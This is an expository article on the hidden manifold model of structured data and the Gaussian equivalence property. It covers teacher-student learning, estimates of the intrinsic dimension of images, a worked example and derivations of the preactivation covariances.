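# The Hidden Manifold Model and the Gaussian Equivalence Property in Neural Networks

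## Background: two-layer networks, preactivations and Gaussian inputs

Physicists and statisticians use the hidden manifold model to generate artificial data sets for studying mathematically how neural networks learn. The model multiplies a short vector of independent Gaussian random numbers by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate of the product. The result is a longer input vector whose coordinates, like the pixels of an image, are correlated and not Gaussian. The label depends only on the short vector. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model and the Gaussian equivalence property, which makes it solvable. According to this property, when the dimensions are large and the weights meet certain conditions, the weighted sums that a network's neurons compute from such an input are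 jointly Gaussian even though the input is not. The network's error then depends on a few averages.

The Gaussian equivalence property extends a theory that physicists developed for much simpler inputs, whose coordinates are independent Gaussian variables. Most of the vocabulary comes from that theory.

### Two-layer networks and their training

A two-layer network turns an input $x$ with $N$ coordinates into a single number. It has $K$ hidden units, or neurons. Unit $k$ has a weight vector $w^k$ of $N$ numbers and computes the weighted sum

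$$\lambda^k = \frac{w^k\!\cdot x}{\sqrt N} = \frac{w^k_1x_1+w^k_2x_2+\dots+w^k_Nx_N}{\sqrt N},$$

which is its preactivation (physicists call it a local field). The factor $1/\sqrt N$ keeps the sum of order one as $N$ grows. The unit then applies a nonlinear activation function $g$, and the network adds up the results with second-layer weights $v^k$:

$$\phi(x;\theta) = \sum_{k=1}^K v^k g(\lambda^k),$$

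where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Two usual choices for $g$ are the rectified linear unit, $\max(0,z)$, and the error function $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

For a sample with input $x$ and label $y$, the squared error is $\tfrac12(\phi(x;\theta)-y)^2$. The test error is its average over fresh samples that played no part in training:

$$\epsilon_g(\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big(\phi(x;\theta)-y\big)^2 .$$

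Stochastic gradient descent reduces the error one sample at a time. At step $\mu$ it moves every weight a little way against the gradient of that sample's squared error, with a step size set by the learning rate $\eta$:

$$\theta_{\mu+1} = \theta_\mu - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\tfrac12\big(\phi(x_\mu;\theta_\mu)-y_\mu\big)^2 .$$

For the weight vector of unit $k$, the step is $-\frac{\eta}{\sqrt N}\,v^k\,\Delta\,g'(\lambda^k)\,x$, where $\Delta=\phi(x;\theta)-y$. This is a multiple of the input $x$, and the factor depends on the sample only through the preactivations and the label. In online (one-pass) learning, every step uses a new sample, so the current weights are statistically independent of the next input. Training that reuses samples loses this independence and is harder to analyze.

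### Teacher, student and independent Gaussian inputs

Nobody can write down the probability distribution of photographs and their labels, so nobody can compute the expectation in the test error for them. The teacher-student setup, which goes back to the physicists Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida, puts a known distribution in its place. The $N$ input coordinates are independent standard Gaussian numbers. A fixed two-layer network with $M$ hidden units, the teacher, computes the label from the input. A separate network with $K$ hidden units, the student, trains on the resulting pairs. If the teacher has weights $\tilde w^m$ and $\tilde v^m$ and preactivations $\nu^m = \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_i \tilde w^m_i x_i$, and both networks use the same $g$, the test error is

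$$\epsilon_g = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^K v^k g(\lambda^k) - \sum_{m=1}^M \tilde v^m g(\nu^m)\Big)^2 .$$

The input now appears only inside the $K+M$ preactivations. For fixed weights each of these is a linear combination of independent Gaussian numbers, so together they form a Gaussian vector, exactly and at every $N$. Covariances determine a Gaussian vector of mean zero completely, and here they are easy to find, since $\mathbb{E}[x_i x_j]$ is 1 for $i=j$ and 0 otherwise:

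$$Q^{k\ell} = \mathbb{E}[\lambda^k\lambda^\ell] = \frac{w^k\!\cdot w^\ell}{N},\qquad R^{km} = \mathbb{E}[\lambda^k\nu^m] = \frac{w^k\!\cdot \tilde w^m}{N},\qquad T^{mn} = \mathbb{E}[\nu^m\nu^n] = \frac{\tilde w^m\!\cdot \tilde w^n}{N}.$$

Physicists call such overlaps order parameters, a general term for the few averages that describe the state of a very large system. With 784 input coordinates and two hidden units on each side, an average over a 784-dimensional space becomes an integral over four variables, and ten overlaps determine the distribution of those four.

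Order parameters are also enough to track training. In the 1990s Biehl, Schwarze, Saad, Solla and Riegler derived differential equations for how $Q$ and $R$ change under online learning, using arguments that were not fully rigorous. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) proved that, over a number of steps proportional to $N$, the true order parameters stay on average within a constant times $1/\sqrt N$ of the solution of the equations. The proof assumes a bounded activation function with bounded first and second derivatives, so it covers the error function but not the rectified linear unit.

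### One neuron on each side

The case $K=M=1$ shows what the order parameters do. Set both second-layer weights to 1 and let $g(z)=\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$. Three numbers remain: $Q$ is the squared length of the student's weight vector divided by $N$, $T$ is the same for the teacher, and $R$ measures how far the two vectors point the same way. Expanding the square in the test error leaves three averages of products of error functions, and each has a closed form as an arcsine. The sum is

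$$\epsilon_g = \frac1\pi\left(\arcsin\frac{Q}{1+Q} + \arcsin\frac{T}{1+T} - 2\arcsin\frac{R}{\sqrt{(1+Q)(1+T)}}\right).$$

Suppose first that $Q=T=1$, so that $R$ is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors. A student at right angles to the teacher has $R=0$ and error 1/3, because the two outputs are then independent and each is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, with variance 1/3. The error falls to about 0.17 at $R=0.5$, about 0.036 at $R=0.9$, and zero at $R=1$. The length of the student's weight vector also matters. A student that points exactly along the teacher but is twice as long ($Q=4$, $R=2$) has an error of about 0.026. Training can be described as the motion of a point in the plane of $Q$ and $R$, whatever the number of weights.

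### How far real images are from this picture

The solution assumes inputs that look like television static. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and a random array of pixel values is practically never a recognisable image. Goldt, Mézard and colleagues described this in terms of dimension. Realistic images fill only a thin set inside the space of all pixel arrays, and a few coordinates within that set are enough to describe each image. They cited earlier measurements that put this dimension at about 14 for MNIST, which contains handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and about 35 for CIFAR10, which contains small colour photographs with 3,072 values each.

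Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. They were estimated from distances between neighbouring data points. In a set of dimension $D$, the number of samples within distance $r$ of a given point grows like $r^D$, so one can estimate $D$ from the ratios between the distances to the first few neighbours. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied a standard estimator of this kind with 3 to 20 neighbours and obtained similar or lower values. They also tested it on images from a generative network whose number of free inputs they controlled, and the estimate was about right when the true value was 10.

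The neighbour-based method gives estimates that are too low at higher dimensions. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, generated images with 100 degrees of freedom, and the method returned between 34 and 40. Their own method uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. Close to the data, the model removes noise in directions perpendicular to the data set, so subtracting the number of these directions from the total number of dimensions gives the dimension of the data set. This method returned 100 and 98 on the two families of synthetic images. On MNIST it gave between 66 (for the digit 1) and 152 (for the digit 9), compared with 13 to 14 for the neighbour-based method. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, found that the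 underestimate grows drastically with the true dimension.

The choice of estimator therefore matters as much as the choice of data. In *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), eight methods applied to the same images of the digit 1 gave estimates from 8 to 85. Preprocessing also affects the estimates. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, traced part of the disagreement to contrast, which varies from image to image and distorts the choice of neighbours. For the koala class of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, equalising the contrast raised one of their estimates from 25 to 72.

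| Estimates | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted by Goldt and colleagues (2020) | 14 | 35 | – |
| Pope and colleagues, neighbour distances | 7–13 | 13–26 | 26–43 |
| Stanczuk and colleagues, diffusion model, digit by digit | 66–152 | – | – |
| 2025 survey, eight methods, digit 1 | 8–85 | – | – |
| Huang and colleagues, five methods, two classes per data set, raw pixels | 12–20 | 16–34 | 21–59 |

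All of these figures are well below the number of pixels. For MNIST, the ratio $D/N$ is about 0.02 with the old figure and about 0.19 with the highest new one. The theory of the hidden manifold model works with any fixed ratio.

Whether such data form a manifold is a separate dispute. A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of one fixed dimension around each of its points. This property is distinct from low dimension. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) gives the examples of a letter Y, which is one-dimensional but not a manifold because three lines meet at its centre, and a sphere of dimension 999,999, which is a manifold but not low-dimensional. Tests on common image collections in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) suggest that the data lie on several disconnected pieces, whose dimensions may differ. A theorem in *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of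 Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) shows that for any finite set of points with any consistent distances between them, some smooth closed two-dimensional surface contains a copy of the set with distances as close to the original ones as one likes, provided that the shape of the surface may depend on the points. The claim that data lie on a smooth low-dimensional manifold therefore places almost no constraint on a finite data set unless it includes limits on volume and curvature. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, note that such quantities are rarely observable for realistic data.

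These objections do not affect the mathematics of the hidden manifold model, because the model defines its manifold by an explicit formula rather than inferring it from images. But they weaken the case that the model resembles real images. The model produces one connected manifold with the same dimension everywhere, and images of ten different digits may well not have that structure.

### The proportional limit and the central limit theorem

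The theory of the model holds in the proportional limit, where $N$, the number of samples $P$ and the length $D$ of the latent vector (the short Gaussian vector behind each input) all grow to infinity. The ratios $\delta=D/N$ and $\alpha=P/N$ stay fixed, as do the numbers of hidden units $K$ and $M$. The number of samples is then comparable to the number of weights, which is a harder regime than the textbook one where samples vastly outnumber parameters. Because the limit also assumes that $D$ is large, it is a questionable approximation at $D=14$ and a better one at $D=100$ or more.

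Large $N$ already helps in the older setup, when the coordinates are independent but not Gaussian. By the central limit theorem, a sum of $N$ independent random numbers of finite variance, divided by $\sqrt N$, approaches a Gaussian as $N$ grows, as long as a few terms don't dominate the sum. A preactivation is such a sum, so the large-$N$ results in *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (2019) hold equally for inputs that take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability. The condition on dominant terms fails if a student puts all its weight on one coordinate, because its preactivation is then proportional to that coordinate and, for ±1 inputs, takes only two values at any $N$.

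If the input vector is jointly Gaussian, the preactivations are Gaussian even when its coordinates are correlated, because every linear combination of the coordinates is Gaussian. The central limit theorem for independent variables does not apply to inputs that are neither Gaussian nor independent. For example, multiplying $N$ independent standard Gaussian numbers by one common random factor, which is 1 or 3 with equal probability, gives uncorrelated coordinates. Yet every preactivation is a mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian, however large $N$ is, because the common factor does not average out.

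Inputs from the hidden manifold model are also dependent, since all $N$ coordinates are functions of the same $D$ latent numbers. Any two coordinates have a correlation of order $1/\sqrt D$ before the nonlinear function is applied. These correlations are weak, but there are about $N^2/2$ pairs, so their combined effect on a weighted sum needs a separate argument.

### Hermite coefficients

The argument requires a way to measure how much of a nonlinear function is linear. Hermite polynomials provide it. The first three are

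$$u,\qquad u^2-1,\qquad u^3-3u ,$$

and for a standard Gaussian $u$ the average product of any two different ones is zero, as is the average of each one alone. In this sense they are orthogonal under the Gaussian distribution, in the way that sines of different frequencies are orthogonal on an interval. Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks*, use the corresponding coefficients of a function $f$, scaled so that their squares add up properly:

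$$\hat f(1)=\mathbb{E}[f(u)\,u],\qquad \hat f(2)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\mathbb{E}[f(u)(u^2-1)],\qquad \hat f(3)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}\,\mathbb{E}[f(u)(u^3-3u)].$$

The squares of all the coefficients, starting from $\hat f(0)=\mathbb{E}[f(u)]$, sum to $\mathbb{E}[f(u)^2]$. For the sign function, $\hat f(1)$ is about 0.80, $\hat f(2)$ is zero and $\hat f(3)$ is about −0.33. For the rectified linear unit, the same three coefficients are 0.5, about 0.28 and zero.

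The coefficients matter because of how they treat correlation. If $u$ and $u'$ are jointly Gaussian, each with mean zero and variance 1, and have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[f(u)f(u')] = \hat f(0)^2 + \hat f(1)^2\rho + \hat f(2)^2\rho^2 + \hat f(3)^2\rho^3 + \dots$$

For the sign function and $\rho=0.1$, the linear term contributes 0.0637 and the cubic term 0.0001. When correlations are as small as $1/\sqrt D$, two coordinates of the input are related almost entirely through the linear part of $f$, and the rest of $f$ acts nearly like independent noise.

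## How the hidden manifold model generates inputs and labels

The hidden manifold model makes each sample from its own latent vector $c$, a list of $D$ independent standard Gaussian numbers. Two things stay fixed for the whole data set: a feature matrix $F$ with $N$ rows and $D$ columns, and a two-layer teacher whose first-layer weight vectors have $D$ entries instead of $N$. Goldt and colleagues usually drew the entries of both at random. The steps for one sample are:

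1. Draw the latent vector $c=(c_1,\dots,c_D)$.
2. Multiply it by the feature matrix: $u_i=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{r=1}^D F_{ir}c_r$ for $i=1,\dots,N$.
3. Apply the folding function $f$ to each coordinate separately: $x_i=f(u_i)$.
4. Compute the label from the latent vector: $y=\sum_{m=1}^M \tilde v^m g(\nu^m)$, with $\nu^m=\frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{r=1}^D \tilde w^m_r c_r$.

The student trains on the pairs $(x,y)$ and has no access to $c$ or $F$. For binary classification, the label is the sign of $y$.

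### A worked example

Let $D=2$, $N=4$ and $f=\mathrm{sign}$, which turns positive numbers into 1 and negative numbers into −1. Take

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\\1.4&0.2\\-0.2&1.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=(0.5,\,-1.2).$$

The product $Fc$ is $(-0.7,\ 1.7,\ 0.46,\ -1.78)$. Dividing by $\sqrt2$ gives $u\approx(-0.49,\ 1.20,\ 0.33,\ -1.26)$, so the input is $x=(-1,1,1,-1)$. For the label, suppose the teacher has two hidden units with weight vectors $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$, second-layer weights of 1 and the activation function $\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$. The preactivations are 0.71 and −0.85, the units output 0.52 and −0.60, and the label is their sum, about −0.08.

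A different latent vector, $c=(1.2,-1.3)$, gives $Fc=(-0.1,\ 2.5,\ 1.42,\ -2.06)$. The signs are the same as before, so the input is again $(-1,1,1,-1)$, but the label is about 0.27. No student can predict both labels correctly. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average label over all latent vectors that produce this input.

In this example, each row of $F$ defines a line through the origin of the latent plane, and the corresponding coordinate of $x$ changes sign across that line. The four lines cut the plane into eight sectors, so only eight of the 16 possible sign patterns occur. For instance, no input can begin with $(1,1,-1)$, because $u_3=0.8u_1+0.6u_2$ is positive whenever $u_1$ and $u_2$ are. The eight patterns still span all four dimensions, even though $u$ always lies in a plane.

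The sign function also discards the length of $c$, since doubling $c$ doesn't change any sign. This matters little in high dimension, where the length is nearly the same for every sample. At $D=100$ it varies by only about 7%.

### Normalisation

The theory needs some conventions about scale. The squares in each row of $F$ should sum to $D$, as they do in the example (to 2). Every $u_i$ is then a standard Gaussian variable, and the Hermite coefficients of $f$ apply to it directly. If the entries of $F$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, the condition holds approximately for large $D$. Two different coordinates have the covariance

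$$\mathbb{E}[u_iu_j]=\frac1D\sum_{r=1}^D F_{ir}F_{jr},$$

which must be of order $1/\sqrt D$. Random rows satisfy this. The example does not, because its first and third coordinates have a correlation of 0.8.

If the average of $f(u)$ is $a$, every preactivation of the student has mean $\frac{a}{\sqrt N}\sum_i w_i$. For the rectified linear unit, $a$ is about 0.40, so a student with 784 weights all equal to 1 would have a preactivation with mean about 11. Goldt and colleagues therefore subtracted the mean from the inputs and rescaled them before training. Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model*, considered only functions with $a=0$ because the final formulas are simpler.

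One further requirement concerns the student's weights. This is the balance condition, and in its simplest form it demands that

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_iF_{ir}$$

stay of order one for every latent coordinate $r$ as $N$ grows. A weight vector that copies one column of $F$ violates it, because the sum is then about $\sqrt N$. Random weights drawn independently of $F$ satisfy it.

### What folding does

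Before $f$ acts, the vectors $u$ fill a flat $D$-dimensional subspace of the input space if $D$ is at most $N$. *Asymptotic Learning Curves for Diffusion Models with Random Features Score* (George and Macris, 2026), which uses the model to study image-generating networks, describes the manifold as a hyperplane that the nonlinear function deforms. In the smallest case, $D=1$, $N=2$ and the two entries of $F$ are 1 and −1, so the points $u=(c,-c)$ form a straight line. The rectified linear unit sends positive $c$ to $(c,0)$ and negative $c$ to $(0,|c|)$, which bends the line into a right angle at the origin.

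The sign function, which Goldt and colleagues used in many of their simulations, is more drastic. It maps each sector of the latent space to a single point, so the inputs are a finite set of corners of a cube rather than a smooth surface, and the word "manifold" applies only loosely.

Goldt and colleagues found that the nonlinearity is essential. With $f(u)=u$, the inputs stay in the flat subspace. Each gradient step adds a multiple of the input to a weight vector, so training never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to that subspace. As a result, two students that started from different random weights disagreed on half of all random Gaussian inputs after training, which is no better than chance, even though a teacher acting on $x$ generated the labels. The sign function and the rectified linear unit push the inputs out into all $N$ directions, and with either one, students of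 a teacher acting on $x$ agreed almost everywhere. The choice between those two functions made no qualitative difference.

### One layer of a generator

One layer of an image generator also performs steps 2 and 3. A generative adversarial network trains a generator, which turns a random vector into an image, against a discriminator, which tries to tell generated images from real ones. Each layer of the generator multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function. The hidden manifold model has one such layer and usually fills the matrix with random numbers, whereas a real generator has several layers and learns its matrices from data. Goldt and colleagues chose this form partly because it connects a solvable model to networks that produce recognisable images.

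### Why the label depends on the latent vector

In image classification, the label does not depend on every pixel. A photograph of a dog is still labelled "dog" if the lawn behind it changes colour. Goldt and colleagues, in their paper on generative models, gave this as the reason for computing the label from the latent vector $c$, which represents the image's higher-level features. The analogy is imperfect because a coordinate of a random latent vector has no meaning comparable to "has ears".

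If the label comes from a teacher acting on the input $x$, a student with at least as many hidden units as the teacher can copy its weights and reach zero error. If the teacher instead acts on the latent coordinates $c$, the student has to work out the relevant combinations of them from the folded input. When the folding function is invertible, as $\tanh$ is, $x$ determines $c$ whenever $F$ has full rank and $D\le N$. But the student would have to undo the folding before applying the teacher's rule, which a network with a single small hidden layer generally cannot do.

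### The latent dimension grows with the input dimension

Goldt and colleagues ran their first experiments with $D=10$ and treated $D$ comparable to $N$ as a separate regime. Their later theory covers this second regime, the proportional limit. At $\delta=D/N=0.1$, for example, an input with 1,000 coordinates is generated from 100 latent numbers, and an input with 10,000 coordinates from 1,000. The manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space, but its dimension grows with $N$. Images are usually thought to behave differently, because photographing the same scene at a higher resolution adds pixels without adding many degrees of freedom.

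The model lets $D$ grow because this makes the correlations between coordinates of $u$ vanish. At $D=10$, these correlations stay at about 0.3 however large $N$ is, and a preactivation need not be close to Gaussian.

The value of $\delta$ also affects learning. With $N=500$, $D=250$ and a fixed training set, Goldt and colleagues found that adding hidden units to the student raised the test error for labels computed from $c$. This is a sign of overfitting, and stopping the training early only partly prevented it. The formula does not require $D<N$. In one simulation $D$ and $N$ were both 1,023, so the inputs no longer came from a lower-dimensional set.

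### Comparison with other data models

If $D=N$, $F$ is $\sqrt D$ times the identity matrix, and $f(u)=u$, then $x=c$, so the hidden manifold model reduces to the classic teacher-student setup with independent Gaussian inputs.

Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, instead added structure by giving the inputs an arbitrary covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and kept a teacher that acts on $x$. In the notation used here, the student's overlaps become $w^k\!\cdot\Sigma w^\ell/N$. The equation for how this overlap changes during training involves $w^k\!\cdot\Sigma^2w^\ell$, whose equation involves $\Sigma^3$, and so on. The chain closes after as many steps as $\Sigma$ has distinct eigenvalues, and the equations depend on $\Sigma$ only through its eigenvalues. Using these equations, Yoshida and Okada found that plateaus, long stretches of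 training in which the error hardly falls, become hard to notice when the eigenvalues are small and spread out.

Yoshida and Okada's model can have exactly the same pairwise correlations as hidden-manifold inputs, since $\Sigma$ can be chosen freely. The review *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (2023) points out that the hidden manifold model is equivalent to a type of Gaussian input, which limits how realistic it can be. The remaining difference is in the labels, because Yoshida and Okada's teacher has no latent vector to act on.

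To separate the effect of the inputs from that of the labels, Goldt and colleagues kept the inputs $x=f(Fc/\sqrt D)$, with $D=10$, and changed only the teacher. For each teacher, they trained pairs of students from independent random starting weights. When the teacher acted on $x$, both students recovered its weights once they had enough hidden units, and they agreed even on random Gaussian inputs that the generator would never produce. When the teacher acted on $c$, the students disagreed on hidden-manifold inputs about as often as they made errors. On Gaussian inputs, students with more hidden units disagreed more, up to half the time. The students had learned the rule on the manifold but no consistent rule outside it, as also happens with networks trained on images of digits.

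Goldt and colleagues also trained 100 networks with 4,096 hidden units each for a single pass through the data and counted how many classified each training example correctly. With inputs from the hidden manifold, nearly every network classified some examples correctly and almost none classified certain others correctly, whether the teacher acted on $x$ or on $c$. No examples stood out as easy or hard when the inputs were independent Gaussians. The difference disappeared when they shuffled the labels, so structured inputs alone do not produce it.

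| Data model | Input | Label computed from | Zero error possible for a student with $K\ge M$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic teacher-student setup | independent Gaussian | $x$ | yes |
| Yoshida and Okada | Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ | $x$ | yes |
| Structured inputs, ordinary teacher | $f(Fc/\sqrt D)$ | $x$ | yes |
| Hidden manifold model | $f(Fc/\sqrt D)$ | $c$ | generally not |

### Variants

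Goldt and colleagues also allow for noise in the input or in the latent vector. Independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on each $x_i$ moves the inputs off the manifold and adds to each preactivation an independent Gaussian term of variance $\sigma^2|w|^2/N$. Noise on the latent vector $c$ moves a point along the manifold. If the input comes from the noisy latent vector and the label from the clean one, the noise limits how well any student can predict the label. Gerace, Loureiro and colleagues make the label random by having a single-unit teacher determine only the probability of each label.

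**Deep generators.** The deep hidden manifold model, which Goldt and colleagues introduced in the paper on generative models, replaces steps 2 and 3 with $x=\mathcal G(c)$, where $\mathcal G$ is a generator with any number of layers. The label still comes from a two-layer teacher acting on $c$. Their generators included a five-layer convolutional network with $D=100$ and $N=3{,}072$. They also trained a normalising flow, a chain of invertible transformations, on CIFAR10. Because each transformation is invertible, $D$ equals $N$ (3,072), so the image has as many degrees of freedom as pixel values. Inputs from a trained generator resemble photographs, but the teacher is random, so the labels are unrelated to what the pictures show.

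**Latent vectors drawn given the label.** The label can also be drawn before the latent vector, which Goldt and colleagues suggested might be more realistic. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) uses a model that draws a label $y=\pm1$, then a Gaussian latent vector $c$ with mean $y\mu$, and maps $c$ to a high-dimensional input. The latent vectors form two clusters, which is closer to how separate classes of images behave. Because the clusters overlap, the label is no longer a function of $c$. If they have equal weight, unit variance in every direction and centres at distance $|\mu|=1$ from the origin, even the best classifier given $c$ is wrong about 16% of the time.

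In *Probing transfer learning with a model of synthetic correlated datasets*, Gerace, Saglietti and colleagues (2021) built two related hidden manifold data sets to study when features learned on one task help with another. They perturbed or replaced rows of the shared feature matrix to imitate a change of style, altered the teacher to imitate a new way of classifying the same images, and changed $D$ to imitate a simpler or richer data set.

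The basic generator is still used. In *Exponential Capacity in Multilayer Hetero-Associative Neural Networks*, Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2026) used it with $f=\mathrm{sign}$ to test a memory network that stores pairs of cues and targets. Such a network cannot store one cue with two different targets, because their contributions cancel, so they filtered out conflicts like the one in the worked example, where one input had two labels.

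## Why preactivations become Gaussian

The Gaussian equivalence property is a central limit theorem for sums whose terms all depend on each other, but any two of them only weakly. The student's preactivations in the hidden manifold model are sums of this kind. Each teacher preactivation $\nu^m$ is exactly Gaussian at any $D$, even without this theorem, because it is a linear combination of the Gaussian numbers $c_r$.

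### The property and its formulas

The folding function $f$ enters only through three averages over a standard Gaussian variable $u$:

$$a=\mathbb{E}[f(u)],\qquad b=\mathbb{E}[u f(u)],\qquad h=\mathbb{E}[f(u)^2].$$

Goldt and colleagues write $c$ for $h$, but here $c$ is the latent vector. In terms of Hermite coefficients, $a$ is $\hat f(0)$, $b$ is $\hat f(1)$, and $h$ is the sum of the squares of all the coefficients.

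The student's weights enter through these quantities:

$$W^{k\ell}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N w_i^kw_i^\ell,\qquad S_r^k=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{i=1}^N w_i^kF_{ir},\qquad L^{k\ell}=\frac1D\sum_{r=1}^D S_r^kS_r^\ell .$$

$W$ measures the overlap between the weight vectors of two student units in the input space. $S^k$ is the weight vector of unit $k$ projected into the latent space, where it has $D$ components, like a teacher's weight vector. $L$ measures the overlap between two of these projected vectors.

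Now let $N$ and $D$ go to infinity with $D/N$, $K$ and $M$ fixed. If the weights satisfy the balance condition, the $K+M$ preactivations $\lambda^k$ and $\nu^m$ are jointly Gaussian. The mean of $\lambda^k$ is $\frac{a}{\sqrt N}\sum_i w_i^k$, the mean of $\nu^m$ is zero, and the covariances are

$$Q^{k\ell}=(h-a^2-b^2)\,W^{k\ell}+b^2L^{k\ell},\qquad R^{km}=\frac bD\sum_{r=1}^D S_r^k\tilde w_r^m,\qquad T^{mn}=\frac1D\sum_{r=1}^D\tilde w_r^m\tilde w_r^n .$$

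In the special case that reduces the model to the classic teacher-student setup, $S^k=w^k$ and these become the overlaps of that setup.

### Deriving the covariances

The derivation starts with two coordinates $u_i$ and $u_j$ before folding. They are jointly Gaussian with variance 1, and their correlation $U_{ij}=\frac1D\sum_r F_{ir}F_{jr}$ is of order $1/\sqrt D$. The Hermite expansion of the folded pair is

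$$\mathbb{E}[f(u_i)f(u_j)] = a^2+b^2U_{ij}+\hat f(2)^2U_{ij}^2+\dots$$

The average product of two Hermite polynomials is zero if their degrees differ and proportional to $U_{ij}^n$ if both have degree $n$. *A general technique for approximating high-dimensional empirical kernel matrices* (2025) lists this identity among its lemmas. The expansion therefore has no mixed terms, and to first order two different inputs have covariance $b^2U_{ij}$.

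The student's covariance is a double sum over the inputs. The terms with $i=j$ involve the variance of a single input, $h-a^2$, and the others involve $b^2U_{ij}$:

$$Q^{k\ell}=(h-a^2)\,W^{k\ell}+\frac{b^2}{N}\sum_{i\ne j}w_i^kw_j^\ell U_{ij}.$$

If the last sum included the terms with $i=j$, it would equal $N L^{k\ell}$ by the definition of $U_{ij}$. Those terms add up to $N W^{k\ell}$ because $U_{ii}=1$, and subtracting them makes the second part $b^2(L^{k\ell}-W^{k\ell})$. Collecting the terms in $W$ then gives the formula for $Q$.

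The sum has about $N^2$ terms of size $1/\sqrt D$. If they all had the same sign, the result would grow like $\sqrt N$. The balance condition guarantees that positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so the result stays of order one.

The covariance between student and teacher is simpler to compute. The correlation between $u_i$ and $c_r$ is $F_{ir}/\sqrt D$, and only the linear part of $f$ contributes because $c_r$ enters linearly. Therefore $\mathbb{E}[f(u_i)c_r]=bF_{ir}/\sqrt D$ exactly, for any $D$, and summing over $i$ and $r$ gives $R$.

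### When the second-order term matters

Dropping the term in $U_{ij}^2$ is harmless for most weight vectors but not for all. If all of a student unit's weights equal 1, the contributions from $U_{ij}^2$ don't cancel, because the squares are all positive. They average $1/D$, so the neglected term adds $\hat f(2)^2N/D$ to the variance. For the rectified linear unit, $\hat f(2)$ is about 0.28, so this adds about 0.80 at $\delta=0.1$. The formula for $Q$ gives only 0.34 for a random feature matrix, so the true variance is more than three times as large.

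The preactivation is still close to Gaussian in this example, because the extra term is proportional to the fluctuation of $|c|^2$, which is a sum of $D$ independent numbers and obeys the central limit theorem. However, the formula for the variance fails. This problem does not arise for odd functions such as the sign function, which have $\hat f(2)=0$. Gerace and colleagues stated their version of the property for odd functions.

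Small errors in every entry of a covariance matrix can thus add up when the weights point in an unfavourable direction. *Deterministic equivalent of the Conjugate Kernel matrix associated to Artificial Neural Networks* (2023) controls the error of such approximations entry by entry, in spectral norm (the largest error that any weight vector of fixed length can produce), and through Stieltjes transforms (functions that encode a matrix's eigenvalues).

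### Why the fourth moments are those of a Gaussian

Many distributions that are not Gaussian have the variance $Q$, so the covariances alone prove little. A Gaussian of mean zero and variance $Q$ has fourth moment $3Q^2$. For several jointly Gaussian variables, the average of a product of four splits into pairs:

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda^1\lambda^2\lambda^3\lambda^4]=Q^{12}Q^{34}+Q^{13}Q^{24}+Q^{14}Q^{23}.$$

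Goldt and colleagues showed that the student's preactivations have this property in the limit. The argument is easiest to follow for one hidden unit and a folding function with $a=0$, so that

$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda^4]=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i,j,k,l}w_iw_jw_kw_l\,\mathbb{E}[x_ix_jx_kx_l].$$

Each term depends on how many of its four indices coincide. When all four differ, the same expansion in small correlations gives, to leading order, $b^4(U_{ij}U_{kl}+U_{ik}U_{jl}+U_{il}U_{jk})$, with one product for each way of pairing the inputs. When two coincide, the squared input contributes a factor of its average, $h$, and the other two inputs form a pair.

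| Indices | Number of arrangements | Leading average | Contribution to $\mathbb{E}[\lambda^4]$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i,j,k,l$ all different | 3 pairings | $b^4U_{ij}U_{kl}$ | $3b^4(L-W)^2$ |
| $i,i,j,k$ | 6 | $h\,b^2U_{jk}$ | $6hb^2\,W(L-W)$ |
| $i,i,j,j$ | 3 | $h^2$ | $3h^2W^2$ |
| $i,i,i,j$ | 4 | $b\,\mathbb{E}[uf(u)^3]\,U_{ij}$ | vanishes as $N$ grows |
| $i,i,i,i$ | 1 | $\mathbb{E}[f(u)^4]$ | vanishes as $N$ grows |

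The first three contributions add up to

$$3\big(b^2(L-W)+hW\big)^2=3Q^2,$$

which is the Gaussian value. The balance condition is needed here too. In each class the calculation ignores the restriction that the indices differ, and the corrections for this are negligible only if the sums in the balance condition stay of order one.

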